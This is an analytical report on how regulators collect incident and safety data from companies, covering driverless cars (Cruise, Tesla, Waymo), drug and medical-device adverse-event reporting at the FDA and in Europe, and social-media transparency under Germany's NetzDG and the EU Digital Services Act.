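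California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said it had seen footage only up to the first stop. It learned about the dragging from another government agency rather than from the reporting forms, asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

Three settlements followed in 2024:

- In June the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, approved a penalty of $112,500.
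- In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also had to give the agency regular figures on its fleet and the miles it drove, which the standing order does not require from anyone.
- In November it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a case if the company meets their conditions. Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

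Quinn Emanuel had found in January that the evidence did not show intent to mislead regulators. The later admission is a reason to be cautious about investigations that companies commission into themselves, including the audit that cleared Honda of deliberate concealment.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which GM had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations across the country within days of the suspension, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. A regulator that can withdraw a licence has much more power over a company than one that can only fine it, but the threat of withdrawal also gives the company a strong motive to play down a bad crash.

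### Why the counts cannot rank companies

Tesla files about 85% of all driver assistance reports, by Lambert's count. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company had a record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. These figures do not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous than other companies', because the order does not collect the mileage needed to compare crash rates. A company with 100 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 20 crashes in 1 million miles. Lambert thinks that Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's. The monthly record could be due to more cars, heavier use, worse software or repairs to Tesla's data collection.

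Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. If a car sends data to its manufacturer after a crash, the manufacturer learns of the crash almost at once. Otherwise, it may learn of the crash only if the driver complains or sues, and the driver may not mention that driver assistance was on. As with the two firms in the detection example, the company with better monitoring will look worse because it reports more of its crashes.

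Comparing driver assistance with automated driving is also difficult. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crashes a year from automated vehicles and 3,700 from cars with driver assistance, although far more cars with driver assistance are on the road. Nearly half of the reports on automated vehicles concern minor crashes that a company would not have to report if the car had only driver assistance. Robotaxis also operate mainly in cities, while many people use driver assistance on motorways, where there are fewer pedestrians and speeds are higher. NHTSA accepts that the order is not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparison and describes it as a way of finding crashes to investigate.

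There are no official crash rates, so companies publish their own. Tesla has claimed that a car using FSD is seven or even ten times safer than human driving. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised Tesla's method in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Citing a Reuters investigation, they objected that Tesla had counted only crashes in its own cars that set off an air bag, and compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Air bags do not open in many of the crashes in the national figures. If they opened in half, a Tesla as safe as the average car would seem to crash half as often as that car. This is the most damaging of the senators' criticisms, because the error always favours Tesla and, according to the senators, federal air bag figures were available. They also pointed out that Tesla had compared its cars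 with an older national fleet that lacks many modern safety features.

Their objection to Tesla's time window is less clear-cut. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, whereas the order uses 30. Tesla says in its published method that the five seconds are meant to include crashes in which the driver took over, or the system shut itself off, shortly beforehand. A five-second window can still miss crashes that FSD set in motion before the driver took over. But a driver who took over 25 seconds before a crash may have caused it alone, and such a crash should not count against the software in a safety rate. The longer window suits a regulator looking for cases to examine. For a published rate, it would be best to give results for both windows.

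The senators also noted that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends Tesla its data, so the worst crashes may be missing from its figures. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor mobile coverage can affect what data it captures.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes considerably more. It reports how many miles its cars have driven in each city without a human driver, and compares their crashes with human crashes of the same severity in the same areas. Its downloadable crash list includes NHTSA report numbers, so readers can check each entry against the federal file. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported on 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The result is not independent, because Waymo employees chose the comparison and supplied the mileage, but outsiders can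 redo the calculation and challenge its assumptions. The distance is too short to say much about deaths, since human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash over it at the average US rate.

California's "disengagement" reports show that knowing each company's mileage is not enough to compare them. The DMV required companies testing automated cars to report each year how far they had driven, and how often the system had failed or the driver had needed to take over for safety. Each company judged for itself whether a takeover had been necessary. For 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, and Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million. By these figures Baidu's cars went a third further between disengagements, but one company might count every precautionary takeover while another left out those it later decided were unnecessary. A company could also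 improve its rate by testing on easier streets or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

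## Side effects of medicines and failures of medical devices

American drug companies have less room for that kind of judgement. When someone who has taken a medicine dies or falls seriously ill in a way the label does not mention, the manufacturer generally has to report the case, even if it is sure the medicine was not to blame. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, relies heavily on these reports. Patients and doctors can report to the agency directly, but about 85% of reports go to the companies, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

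### The fifteen-day rule

The rule dates from 1985 and applies to every company with an approved drug. The current text, in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, defines an adverse drug experience very broadly, as any adverse event associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". This includes overdoses, withdrawal symptoms and a drug's failure to work.

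The company then has to decide whether the event was both serious and unexpected. An event is serious if the patient died, was at immediate risk of dying, had to go into hospital or stay there longer, suffered a lasting disability, or had a baby with a birth defect. The company's doctors may also class an event as serious if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes, such as intensive emergency care for an allergic reaction. But a reaction does not count as life-threatening just because a more severe one could have killed someone, so the rule leaves out many near misses.

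An event is "unexpected" if the drug's current label does not list it, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. An event also counts as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the label describes.

Suppose a medicine's label mentions raised liver enzymes, an early sign of liver damage. On 3 March a nurse phones the manufacturer about a patient who is in hospital because part of the liver has died. The case is serious because of the hospital stay, and unexpected because dead tissue is much worse than raised enzymes. The company must report it by 18 March, even though the patient also drinks heavily. If the company receives a biopsy result on 25 March, it must send a follow-up by 9 April.

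The 15 days start when the company first receives the information, from any source and any country. That starting point is much harder to dispute than California's, which is "discovering" a critical safety incident. The rule also covers the phone calls that the early warning rule for carmakers leaves out. A distributor named on the label can send a report to the company that holds the approval instead of to the FDA, but must do so within five days.

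The rule does not require proof of causation because a single case can rarely provide it. If a 70-year-old with diabetes has a heart attack while taking a new pill, the cause could be the pill, the diabetes or neither. The FDA can hope to tell these apart only by looking at many cases together. If companies left out the cases they considered coincidental, the agency could miss a real pattern. The reports include some evidence about cause, such as the patient's other medicines, whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether they came back when the patient took it again. The rule also makes it easier for companies to be candid because a report does not count as an admission, so a company can send one and still deny in court that its drug did any harm.

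As an exception, a company has to send a 15-day report on an event in a study it runs after approval only if it concludes that there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the event. This excludes many events that the drug did not cause, since people in drug trials are often ill and have many unrelated problems. But it also leaves the company to judge causation in the setting where the evidence is usually best.

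Most other events go into periodic reports, which are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. These contain an individual report for each event that was not serious, or that was serious but already on the label. They also include the company's analysis of the period and a history of what it did in response, such as changing the label. They leave out most events from foreign sales, so if a patient in Germany dies of a side effect that the American label already lists, the company does not have to report the death under this rule. A known side effect can also become much more common without triggering a 15-day report. Companies once had to send expedited reports of such increases, but the FDA revoked the requirement in 1997.

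A trigger this broad produces millions of reports. By March 2026 the FDA's drug database held 32.8 million, including 2.9 million that involved a death, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System*. These totals don't show how many people the drugs killed, but the reports are useful for finding patterns to investigate, which is much how NHTSA uses its crash reports.

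Companies must keep records of every adverse event they know about, including raw data and letters, for ten years. If a company fails to keep these records or make its reports, the FDA may withdraw approval of the drug. This penalty is much more severe than any fine in the vehicle cases, but imposing it would also take the drug away from patients who need it.

### How often companies report late

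*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) uses the FDA's database to examine reports from 2004 to 2014 that companies had to send within 15 days. Of 1.6 million reports, 160,383 (about 10%) were late, and about 40,500 of the late ones involved a death, according to BioPharma Dive.

More worryingly, companies were more likely to be late when the patient had died. This may have an innocent explanation. Karaca-Mandic said in Minnesota Daily's *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events* that investigating a case can take longer than 15 days, and deaths may well take longest, since the company may have to wait for hospital records or an autopsy. However, the rule already allows for this, because a company is supposed to send what it has by day 15 and follow up when it learns more. A Tufts University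 researcher quoted in BioPharma Dive warned against putting speed ahead of accuracy, but companies can correct an early report, and the FDA cannot act on a report it has not received.

The study could not show whether anyone delayed on purpose, and it covered only reports that reached the FDA. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Research reveals drug manufacturers delay reporting patient harm to FDA*, Karaca-Mandic pointed out that a company could class a serious event as non-serious and so avoid the deadline. The data would not show that company's report as late. The 10% figure is therefore best read as a minimum for how often companies broke the rule.

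### Inspections in Europe

Somebody has to inspect a company's files to find reports it never sent, and European drug law provides for this in some detail. A company that sells a medicine must name a qualified person for drug safety, who is responsible for the system that collects and reports side effects, and must keep a "master file" describing that system. Inspectors can arrive unannounced if necessary. They can read the records of the company and of any contractor that does safety work for it, and compare them with the master file. NHTSA, by contrast, for years did not use its similar power over carmakers' records.

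The inspections are usually cooperative. Inspectors list what is wrong, the company proposes how to fix it, and the inspectors may come back to check. Roche's qualified person said, in evidence quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Roche Registration Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health* (2015), that companies tend to accept inspectors' findings without question, even when the findings do not strictly follow from the rules, hoping to influence the tone of the final report.

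The best-known of these inspections was of Roche, the Swiss drug company. In January 2012 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) began a routine inspection of Roche's British headquarters. The inspectors made three "critical" findings, a grade for failings that harm patients, could endanger public health or seriously break the law. They were particularly concerned about Access Solutions, a programme that Roche's American affiliate Genentech ran to help patients with insurance and funding for their medicines. Genentech and a contractor had received reports of adverse events through the programme and had not passed them on.

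During the inspection Roche identified about 80,000 reports from the programme that nobody had assessed to decide whether European authorities should receive them. They included 15,161 deaths, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug regulation in the EU. The programme recorded every death among its patients, whatever the cause, so that it knew when to stop insurance claims and shipments of medicine. The total therefore does not show how many deaths the medicines may have caused. The reports went unassessed for so long because staff recorded deaths for an administrative purpose and the people who assessed drug safety did not look at those records.

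How many reports Roche should have sent is unclear. A Roche spokesman later said that the 80,000 had come down to about 23,000, according to Fox News. But in 2012 the EMA had used "around 23,000" for a separate group of cases, those with problems in Roche's ordinary reporting systems, so the spokesman may have confused the two figures. In 2013, Genentech found about 1.2 million more records from Access Solutions that might contain safety data. The MHRA brought forward its return inspection of Roche to that autumn, this time covering both Britain and the United States.

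The European Medicines Agency reviewed the extra data on 19 medicines authorised across the EU, and on others authorised by individual countries. In November 2013 it announced that it had found no important new safety concerns, and it left its advice to patients unchanged. This is good evidence that the missing reports had not hidden a major danger. The failure still mattered, because Roche could not have known what the reports would show before anybody assessed them.

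The legal case took much longer. In October 2012 the EMA opened an infringement procedure against Roche, the first under a 2007 regulation that allows the European Commission to fine a drug company up to 5% of its annual EU turnover. Roche faced a fine of up to $685 million, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. The EMA sent the Commission its report in April 2014. The Commission sent the case back for more investigation in July 2015 and received a final report a year later. Information in such a procedure is confidential, according to the EMA's *Infringement procedure against Roche*, so outsiders cannot check how many of the cases Roche should have reported.

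Meanwhile Roche challenged the second inspection in court. It argued that the MHRA had been gathering evidence for the infringement case without proper warning, and that with a warning Roche could have consulted lawyers and considered whether to stay silent. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge in December 2015, noting that the MHRA could not impose the European fine itself and that Roche would have full rights of defence before the bodies that could. That is a reasonable answer on Roche's legal rights, but inspectors learn a lot because companies speak openly to them, and companies may be less open if they expect their answers to reach the people deciding on a fine.

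In December 2017 the Commission closed the case "without penalty", according to the European Commission's *Pharma investigations* (2017). It had never formally set out its objections to Roche. The Commission was satisfied with Roche's improvements, and Roche said it accepted all the inspection findings, according to the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*. Van Bael & Bellis' *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), a law firm's note, welcomed the decision as a sign that the Commission cared more about compliance than about fines. Another company might conclude that it could repair its system after an inspection and pay nothing. The infringement procedure took more than five years, although inspectors had needed only two visits, lasting about a week in total, to find a problem that Roche's own reports had not revealed.

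### GlaxoSmithKline and the Avandia studies

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) withheld study data, which is much better evidence of whether a drug causes harm than Roche's unassessed reports, which came mostly from an insurance helpline. In July 2012 the company pleaded guilty to three criminal charges in the United States, one of them for failing to report safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia. According to the Justice Department, GSK had left data out of its reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007, including data from two studies it had carried out because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart. GSK paid about $243 million for the Avandia charge, as part of a $3 billion settlement that was mostly about how it had marketed its drugs.

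The public learned of the possible danger from outside researchers. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic combined the results of 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher for patients on Avandia. They got many of the results from an online register that GSK had agreed to set up in 2004, when it settled a lawsuit accusing it of hiding unfavourable studies of its antidepressant Paxil. The size of the risk is still disputed. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a new review of a large trial did not confirm the increase in heart attacks. GSK was guilty whether or not Avandia raised the risk, because it had a duty to send in the data whatever it showed.

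Since 2007 a US law has also required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing the main data collection. If a sponsor ignores a notice of violation for 30 days, the FDA can fine it up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation. The agency did not send its first such notice until April 2021, to the biotechnology company Acceleron Pharma, and had not fined anyone by then. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* on 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had submitted results for 64% of the trials, and had done so on time for 41%. Sponsors have to register a trial when it starts, so anyone can see which results are missing, but there is no such register against which to check incident reports.

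### Late reports on devices

Makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their product may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they happened again, so the duty covers near misses. When a company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, it has five working days to report the event. European deadlines are stricter. Companies there have two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten to report a death and 15 to report other serious incidents, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*.

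In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St Louis and colleagues examined how well device makers met the American deadline. For each of 4.4 million first reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a misleading headline figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline. About 600,000 were definitely late, two-thirds of them by more than five months. The other 685,000 had a missing or impossible date, such as one implying that the FDA received the report before the manufacturer learned of the event, so nobody knows how many of those were late. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late. Still, the date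 is basic information, and Honda's blank date fields show how much can go wrong when it is missing. The researchers recommended that the FDA require the date in electronic reports.

Unlike the drug companies, device makers do not seem to have been slower to report deaths than other events. About 7% of the reports of deaths were definitely late, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. However, the figure for deaths may be too low, because companies often file a death under injuries or malfunctions, as MedTech Dive notes in its account of the study. More troublingly, among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of device, compared with 6.9% for the lowest.

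Three of the 3,028 manufacturers sent more than half of the late reports. Becton Dickinson (BD), which makes infusion pumps, sent 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and the dental company Dentsply 10.1% (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports resulted from an inspection in March 2020, after which it reviewed two million service records dating from 2018. The company said it had found the events during this review and had not held back customer complaints.

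If that is right, BD looks worse in the study partly because somebody made it search its records more thoroughly. But BD had those records all along, so its explanation implies that it had failed to recognise reportable events in its own files.

The late reports about one glucose monitor, which made up 7% of all late reports, are harder to explain innocently. Its manufacturer steadily sent other reports on time throughout the period, but sent all of the late ones in the month it recalled the device. The investigation that led to the recall may also have turned up the old cases, or the company may already have had them and held them back until it decided on a recall. The dates don't show which happened, and Everhart's team did not claim to know why companies reported late.

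Late reporting matters most when timely reports would have led to an earlier recall. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021 because the foam that muffled their noise could break down. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica later found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before it told the FDA. Everhart's team would prefer a system that relied less on manufacturers. If hospitals recorded each device's identifying code in patients' records and insurance claims, researchers could look for harm without waiting for the company to report it.

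### Reports that the FDA kept from the public

Even when device makers reported on time, doctors often could not see the reports. For about twenty years the FDA allowed some companies to send it summaries that did not appear in MAUDE, its public database of device failures. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* exposed the scale of this practice in March 2019.

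The FDA began the programme, known as alternative summary reporting, because thousands of device reports were arriving every month and it had about 15 people to review them. Many reports described known problems, and Larry Kessler, then an official at the agency, called reading them one by one "mind-numbing". Companies could apply for an exemption that let them send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead of individual reports of known problems. Reviewers could then look for new problems or sudden increases. Deaths still required an individual public report.

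At first the FDA published its list of exempt devices, which was short. The list grew to about a hundred devices, and the agency stopped publishing it. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA in 2016 and early 2017, told the journalists that he had never heard of the programme.

Surgical staplers cut and seal tissue at the same time, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails on a major blood vessel. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden one. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, searched the public database after a stapler locked during an operation and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

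The FDA said that the programme covered well-known risks and let it review reports more efficiently. That may be true for the agency's own staff, who could see all the reports, but a surgeon choosing between two staplers may not know the same risks. A former manager at a device company told the journalists that sales representatives could print out only the public reports on a product and show them to doctors. The exemption also made trends misleading. Medtronic reported about 1,000 problems with surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it had lost its exemption, and someone who did not know about the exemption would probably have thought that the staples had become far more dangerous.

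Under another exemption, a device maker sued by large numbers of patients could file a single public report with a spreadsheet attached for the FDA. One such report, on the mesh that surgeons use to support pelvic organs, covered 1,175 injured patients but looked like one injury in the database. In February 2019 the FDA showed an outside panel of advisers 476 adverse events from 2017 for one type of mesh. It did not tell them about nearly 12,000 injury reports that eight mesh makers had sent under this exemption in the same year. The FDA said those reports lacked enough detail to show whether they were relevant, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. That is a fair point about allegations in lawsuits, but the agency could have told the panel the reports existed and let it decide how much weight to give them. The FDA did order that type of mesh off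 the market in April 2019.

The FDA ended alternative summary reporting in June 2019 and released the old files. MedTech Dive reported that companies had filed more than six million reports under the programme since 1997, using 108 exemptions. Over 350,000 of them concerned breast implants, according to the ICIJ, a consortium of journalists that had investigated implants the year before. The FDA also reviewed the safety of surgical staplers and tightened its oversight of them.

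Makers of more than 5,500 types of device could still summarise many malfunctions in one report, though not serious injuries, and these summaries appear in the public database. When the FDA announced the end of the old programme, it did not commit to stopping summaries of lawsuits, or of deaths recorded in the registers that medical societies use to track patients with certain implants. In March 2026 it launched a single search tool for reports on drugs, vaccines and other products, with devices due to follow in May, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. The tool should make individual reports easier to find, but anyone who counts the results will still undercount patients wherever one entry covers hundreds of them.

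## Social media in Europe: complaint counts, regulator requests and researcher access

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, made large social networks publish regular reports on complaints about illegal posts. Users could complain about any post that seemed to break certain criminal laws, such as the ban on inciting hatred. The network then had 24 hours to remove an obviously illegal post and a week to decide harder cases. The reports gave the public its first figures on how many complaints the networks received and how they handled them.

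### Facebook's complaint count

For the second half of 2018, Twitter reported 256,462 complaints and YouTube 250,957. Although Facebook had far more users in Germany than Twitter, it reported 500, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law.

Much of the difference in complaint counts came from how each company collected complaints. Twitter and YouTube let users report a post under the German law, NetzDG, from their ordinary reporting menus. Facebook's ordinary report button was for posts that broke its own rules, and users had to find a separate form to complain under NetzDG. Facebook counted only the complaints made on that form, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019).

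Suppose 100 people report the same illegal post, 95 with the report button and five with the separate complaint form. Facebook would count only the five complaints made on the form, while a network with a single menu might count nearly 100. Facebook might still delete the post under its own rules, so a low count does not show that it left illegal posts online.

In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, fined Facebook €2 million over its report for the first half of 2018. Facebook had listed 1,704 complaints and 362 removals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million for violation of hate speech law*. In a press release quoted by Basic Thinking (2019), a German technology site, the office said Facebook had listed only a fraction of the complaints, which gave the public a distorted picture. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported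 that the office also found Facebook had not clearly explained how it organised its complaint handling, or shown whether it told complainants the reasons for its decisions.

Facebook said the law was unclear, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019). The objection was reasonable, because someone who flags a post as hate speech is not necessarily alleging a crime, and a count of every flag would have mixed illegal posts with merely rude ones. But Facebook had created the two channels itself and could have published a count for each.

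Removal rates provide little evidence that people who take the trouble to find a form make better complaints. Facebook removed about 21% of what people complained about in the first half of 2018, and YouTube removed 22% in the second half. Twitter, however, removed only 9%.

In *Regulating transparency?*, Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues (2020) examined how Facebook and Twitter had implemented the law. They argued that transparency rules often fail to produce meaningful transparency, especially when companies use "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users. Honda and the drug companies mishandled complaints they had already received. Facebook could also influence how many complaints it received, because it designed the page on which people made them.

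NetzDG required networks to offer a complaint procedure that was easy to recognise and directly accessible. Checking whether they did was a focus of the Federal Office of Justice's work, according to a government answer in kleineAnfragen's *Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Medien*. In a statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, the office said that it had opened about 1,440 proceedings by the end of May 2020 and closed 583. It had imposed only one fine. The maximum possible fine was €50 million. Facebook had announced an objection to its fine in 2019, according to CMS Law-Now's *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act* (2019), and ten months later the fine was still not final.

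### What the Digital Services Act added

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since replaced most of NetzDG. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use each month. The European Commission supervises these services itself and has several ways to get data out of them:

| Duty or power | What it produces | Who sees it |
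|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Counts of complaints, removals and appeals | The public |
| Moderation database | The reasons for each decision to restrict a post or account | The public |
| Annual audit | An outside firm's opinion on whether the platform meets its duties | The Commission, then the public, with redactions |
| Information request | Answers and documents on subjects the Commission chooses | The Commission |
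| Inspection | Copies of records and explanations of algorithms, obtained at the company's premises | The Commission |
| Researcher access | Data for studying risks to society | Eligible researchers |

At first each company chose its own format for transparency reports. Since July 2025 companies have had to collect the figures for a standard template, which covers both complaints about illegal content and removals under the platform's own rules. A platform can therefore no longer leave a whole channel out of its report just because it removed the content under its own rules.

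A template does not help if users cannot find the complaint form. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was still making it too hard to report illegal content. Users needed between 11 and 20 clicks to reach the reporting tools, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). In November 2026 Meta promised to cut this to two clicks and to remove messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer first. Meta avoided a fine by making these commitments, according to Stanciuc's *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026).

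Meta has four months to make the changes. If they work, its count of complaints about illegal content should rise in 2027 even if users don't post more of it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, called the changes superficial and pointed out that they don't solve other problems, such as unjustified account suspensions.

The Commission can ask a company for information by simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or by formal decision, which it must answer. In both cases, the Commission can fine the company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €1 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's AI law. A company therefore risks less by ignoring a simple request than by answering it incompletely, although the Commission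 can then make the request binding.

The maximum fine for breaching the DSA's main duties is 6% of turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Companies have fought these duties in court. Amazon won an interim order that let it delay publishing information about its advertisers, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned the order.

The public rarely sees what companies tell the Commission. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* notes that the Commission presumes its information requests and the evidence it collects should not be disclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot check a company's answers, as with California's confidential incident reports.

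Audits are partly public, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, write that auditors have mostly checked whether procedures exist. X (formerly Twitter) received the only critical report in the first round and then changed auditors. It may have had other reasons for the change, but the example may make auditors who want to keep their clients less willing to criticise them. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the DSA has not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' safeguards against harmful advertising work.

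In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large services. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports, from a conference talk, that the Commission listed it as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI systems.

### The moderation database

When a platform removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account, it generally has to give the user a statement of reasons. It also has to send a copy, without personal data, to the Commission's public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out that earlier reports usually gave totals for six months or more, whereas the database receives individual decisions continuously. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day.

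All eight platforms met the legal requirements, but most left out important details that the form made optional. A significant share of the data was inconsistent, either within the database or with the platforms' own transparency reports. The Commission's design partly caused these problems, because the database had no proper way to record action against an account rather than a post. A platform that suspended a user for a hundred abusive messages had to report the suspension on a form meant for a single piece of content.

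The platforms also differed greatly in the types of restriction and content they reported, how quickly they acted and how far they relied on automation. Some of this variation reflects differences between the services, since a video site and a professional network attract different posts. But the study attributes part of it to how closely each platform followed the database's requirements.

The choice of category causes a similar problem. If two platforms remove the same racist joke, one might file it under illegal or harmful speech and the other under violations of its terms of service. Both labels could be accurate, but a count of hate speech would include only the first platform's removal. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) describes the database as overwhelmingly a record of how platforms apply their own contractual rules, so it compares the database's categories with those rules.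 If none of the categories fits a post, even a careful company will label such posts inconsistently.

According to the same study, earlier research found that the database makes moderation data formally available without providing substantive transparency. One reason is that the statements do not include the posts themselves. A reader can see that a platform removed a post as hate speech but cannot check whether it was hate speech or find similar posts that the platform left online.

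### X's restrictions on researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers a way to examine the posts. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the platform. Anyone can read a public post on X, but studying a million posts requires software to collect them. Researchers can use an application programming interface (API), a channel through which the platform supplies data to other programs. They can also scrape the site, using their own software to copy what appears on its pages.

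The duty began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. The Commission's first information request, on 12 October, asked about it among other subjects, and X launched an application process about four weeks later. The timing suggests that the request had some effect. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that for the first five months X had no defined way of assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees working on them, all part-time. It sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but gave them two weeks to answer its own questions.

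On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. A third of it was for restricting researchers, and the rest for misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate public advertising archive. The fine was lower than expected, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) sets out X's arguments in detail.

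The DSA gives access to researchers who use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. X's first defence was that the data therefore had to contribute directly and exclusively to that purpose. On that reading, X could turn away a researcher who wanted to compare interference in European elections with interference elsewhere, even if the comparison would help explain the interference in Europe. The Commission found this reading too narrow. As with Honda's reading of "notice", X's interpretation has some support in the wording, but it would exclude much of the research that the rule is meant to allow.

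X also refused researchers based outside the EU, partly because of the risks of sending personal data abroad. The Commission answered that the research must concern risks in the EU but the researcher can be based elsewhere, and that X is responsible for making any transfer comply with data protection law. X's more general privacy argument was weak because X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

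X defended its fees by arguing that researchers commonly pay for data and often have grants for it, and that free scraping could reduce its revenue from developers who would otherwise buy access. X could lose this revenue if commercial users can pass themselves off as researchers, but that does not justify charging people whom the law entitles to access. The Commission concluded that charging fees without offering an alternative unlawfully restricted research.

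X's security argument was stronger. It said scrapers can strain its servers with millions or even billions of requests, and can help people create fake accounts or monitor users. It cited Clearview, which scraped large numbers of photographs from social media. X cannot tell from the traffic alone whether a scraper belongs to a university or to a company like Clearview. But its terms banned all scraping without a separate agreement, and the Commission found that such a ban contradicts Article 40(12). Under the decision, eligible researchers may scrape without asking first, but if X blocks them they may have to show that they qualify.

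X also limited researchers to one million posts a month. It said that one applicant had asked for only 250,000 and that other platforms had much lower limits. Twitter had once given academics far more, but X argued that regulators should not hold a company's past generosity against it, because that would discourage companies from doing more than the law requires. That concern is reasonable, but the old programme is good evidence that X could supply more. The Commission found the limit inadequate, but did not find that the usual six-month access period, which X had offered to extend, was a breach.

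X also made a fair criticism of the evidence. The Commission had closely examined a small sample of rejected applications, chosen because X's reasons looked especially flawed. Such a sample can show that X made bad decisions, but not how often. The 4.7% acceptance rate doesn't show how often either, because some of the rejected applications may have been poor. It is hard to believe, though, that nearly all of them were.

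### What followed in 2026

In January 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision, four months before the Commission did. They called the finding on researchers a "minor technicality" and accused the Commission of using it as a pretext to punish X for allowing open debate, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). The finding did not require X to remove any posts, and X was already selling the same data.

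X challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February. It disputes its liability for the alleged breaches and the Commission's handling of evidence, among other grounds, according to MLex's *Details of X's Digital Services Act appeal published in EU Official Journal* (2026). In September the US Justice Department asked to intervene on X's side, according to ADF's *X v. The European Commission*. ADF's international arm is supporting X in the case, which is still pending.

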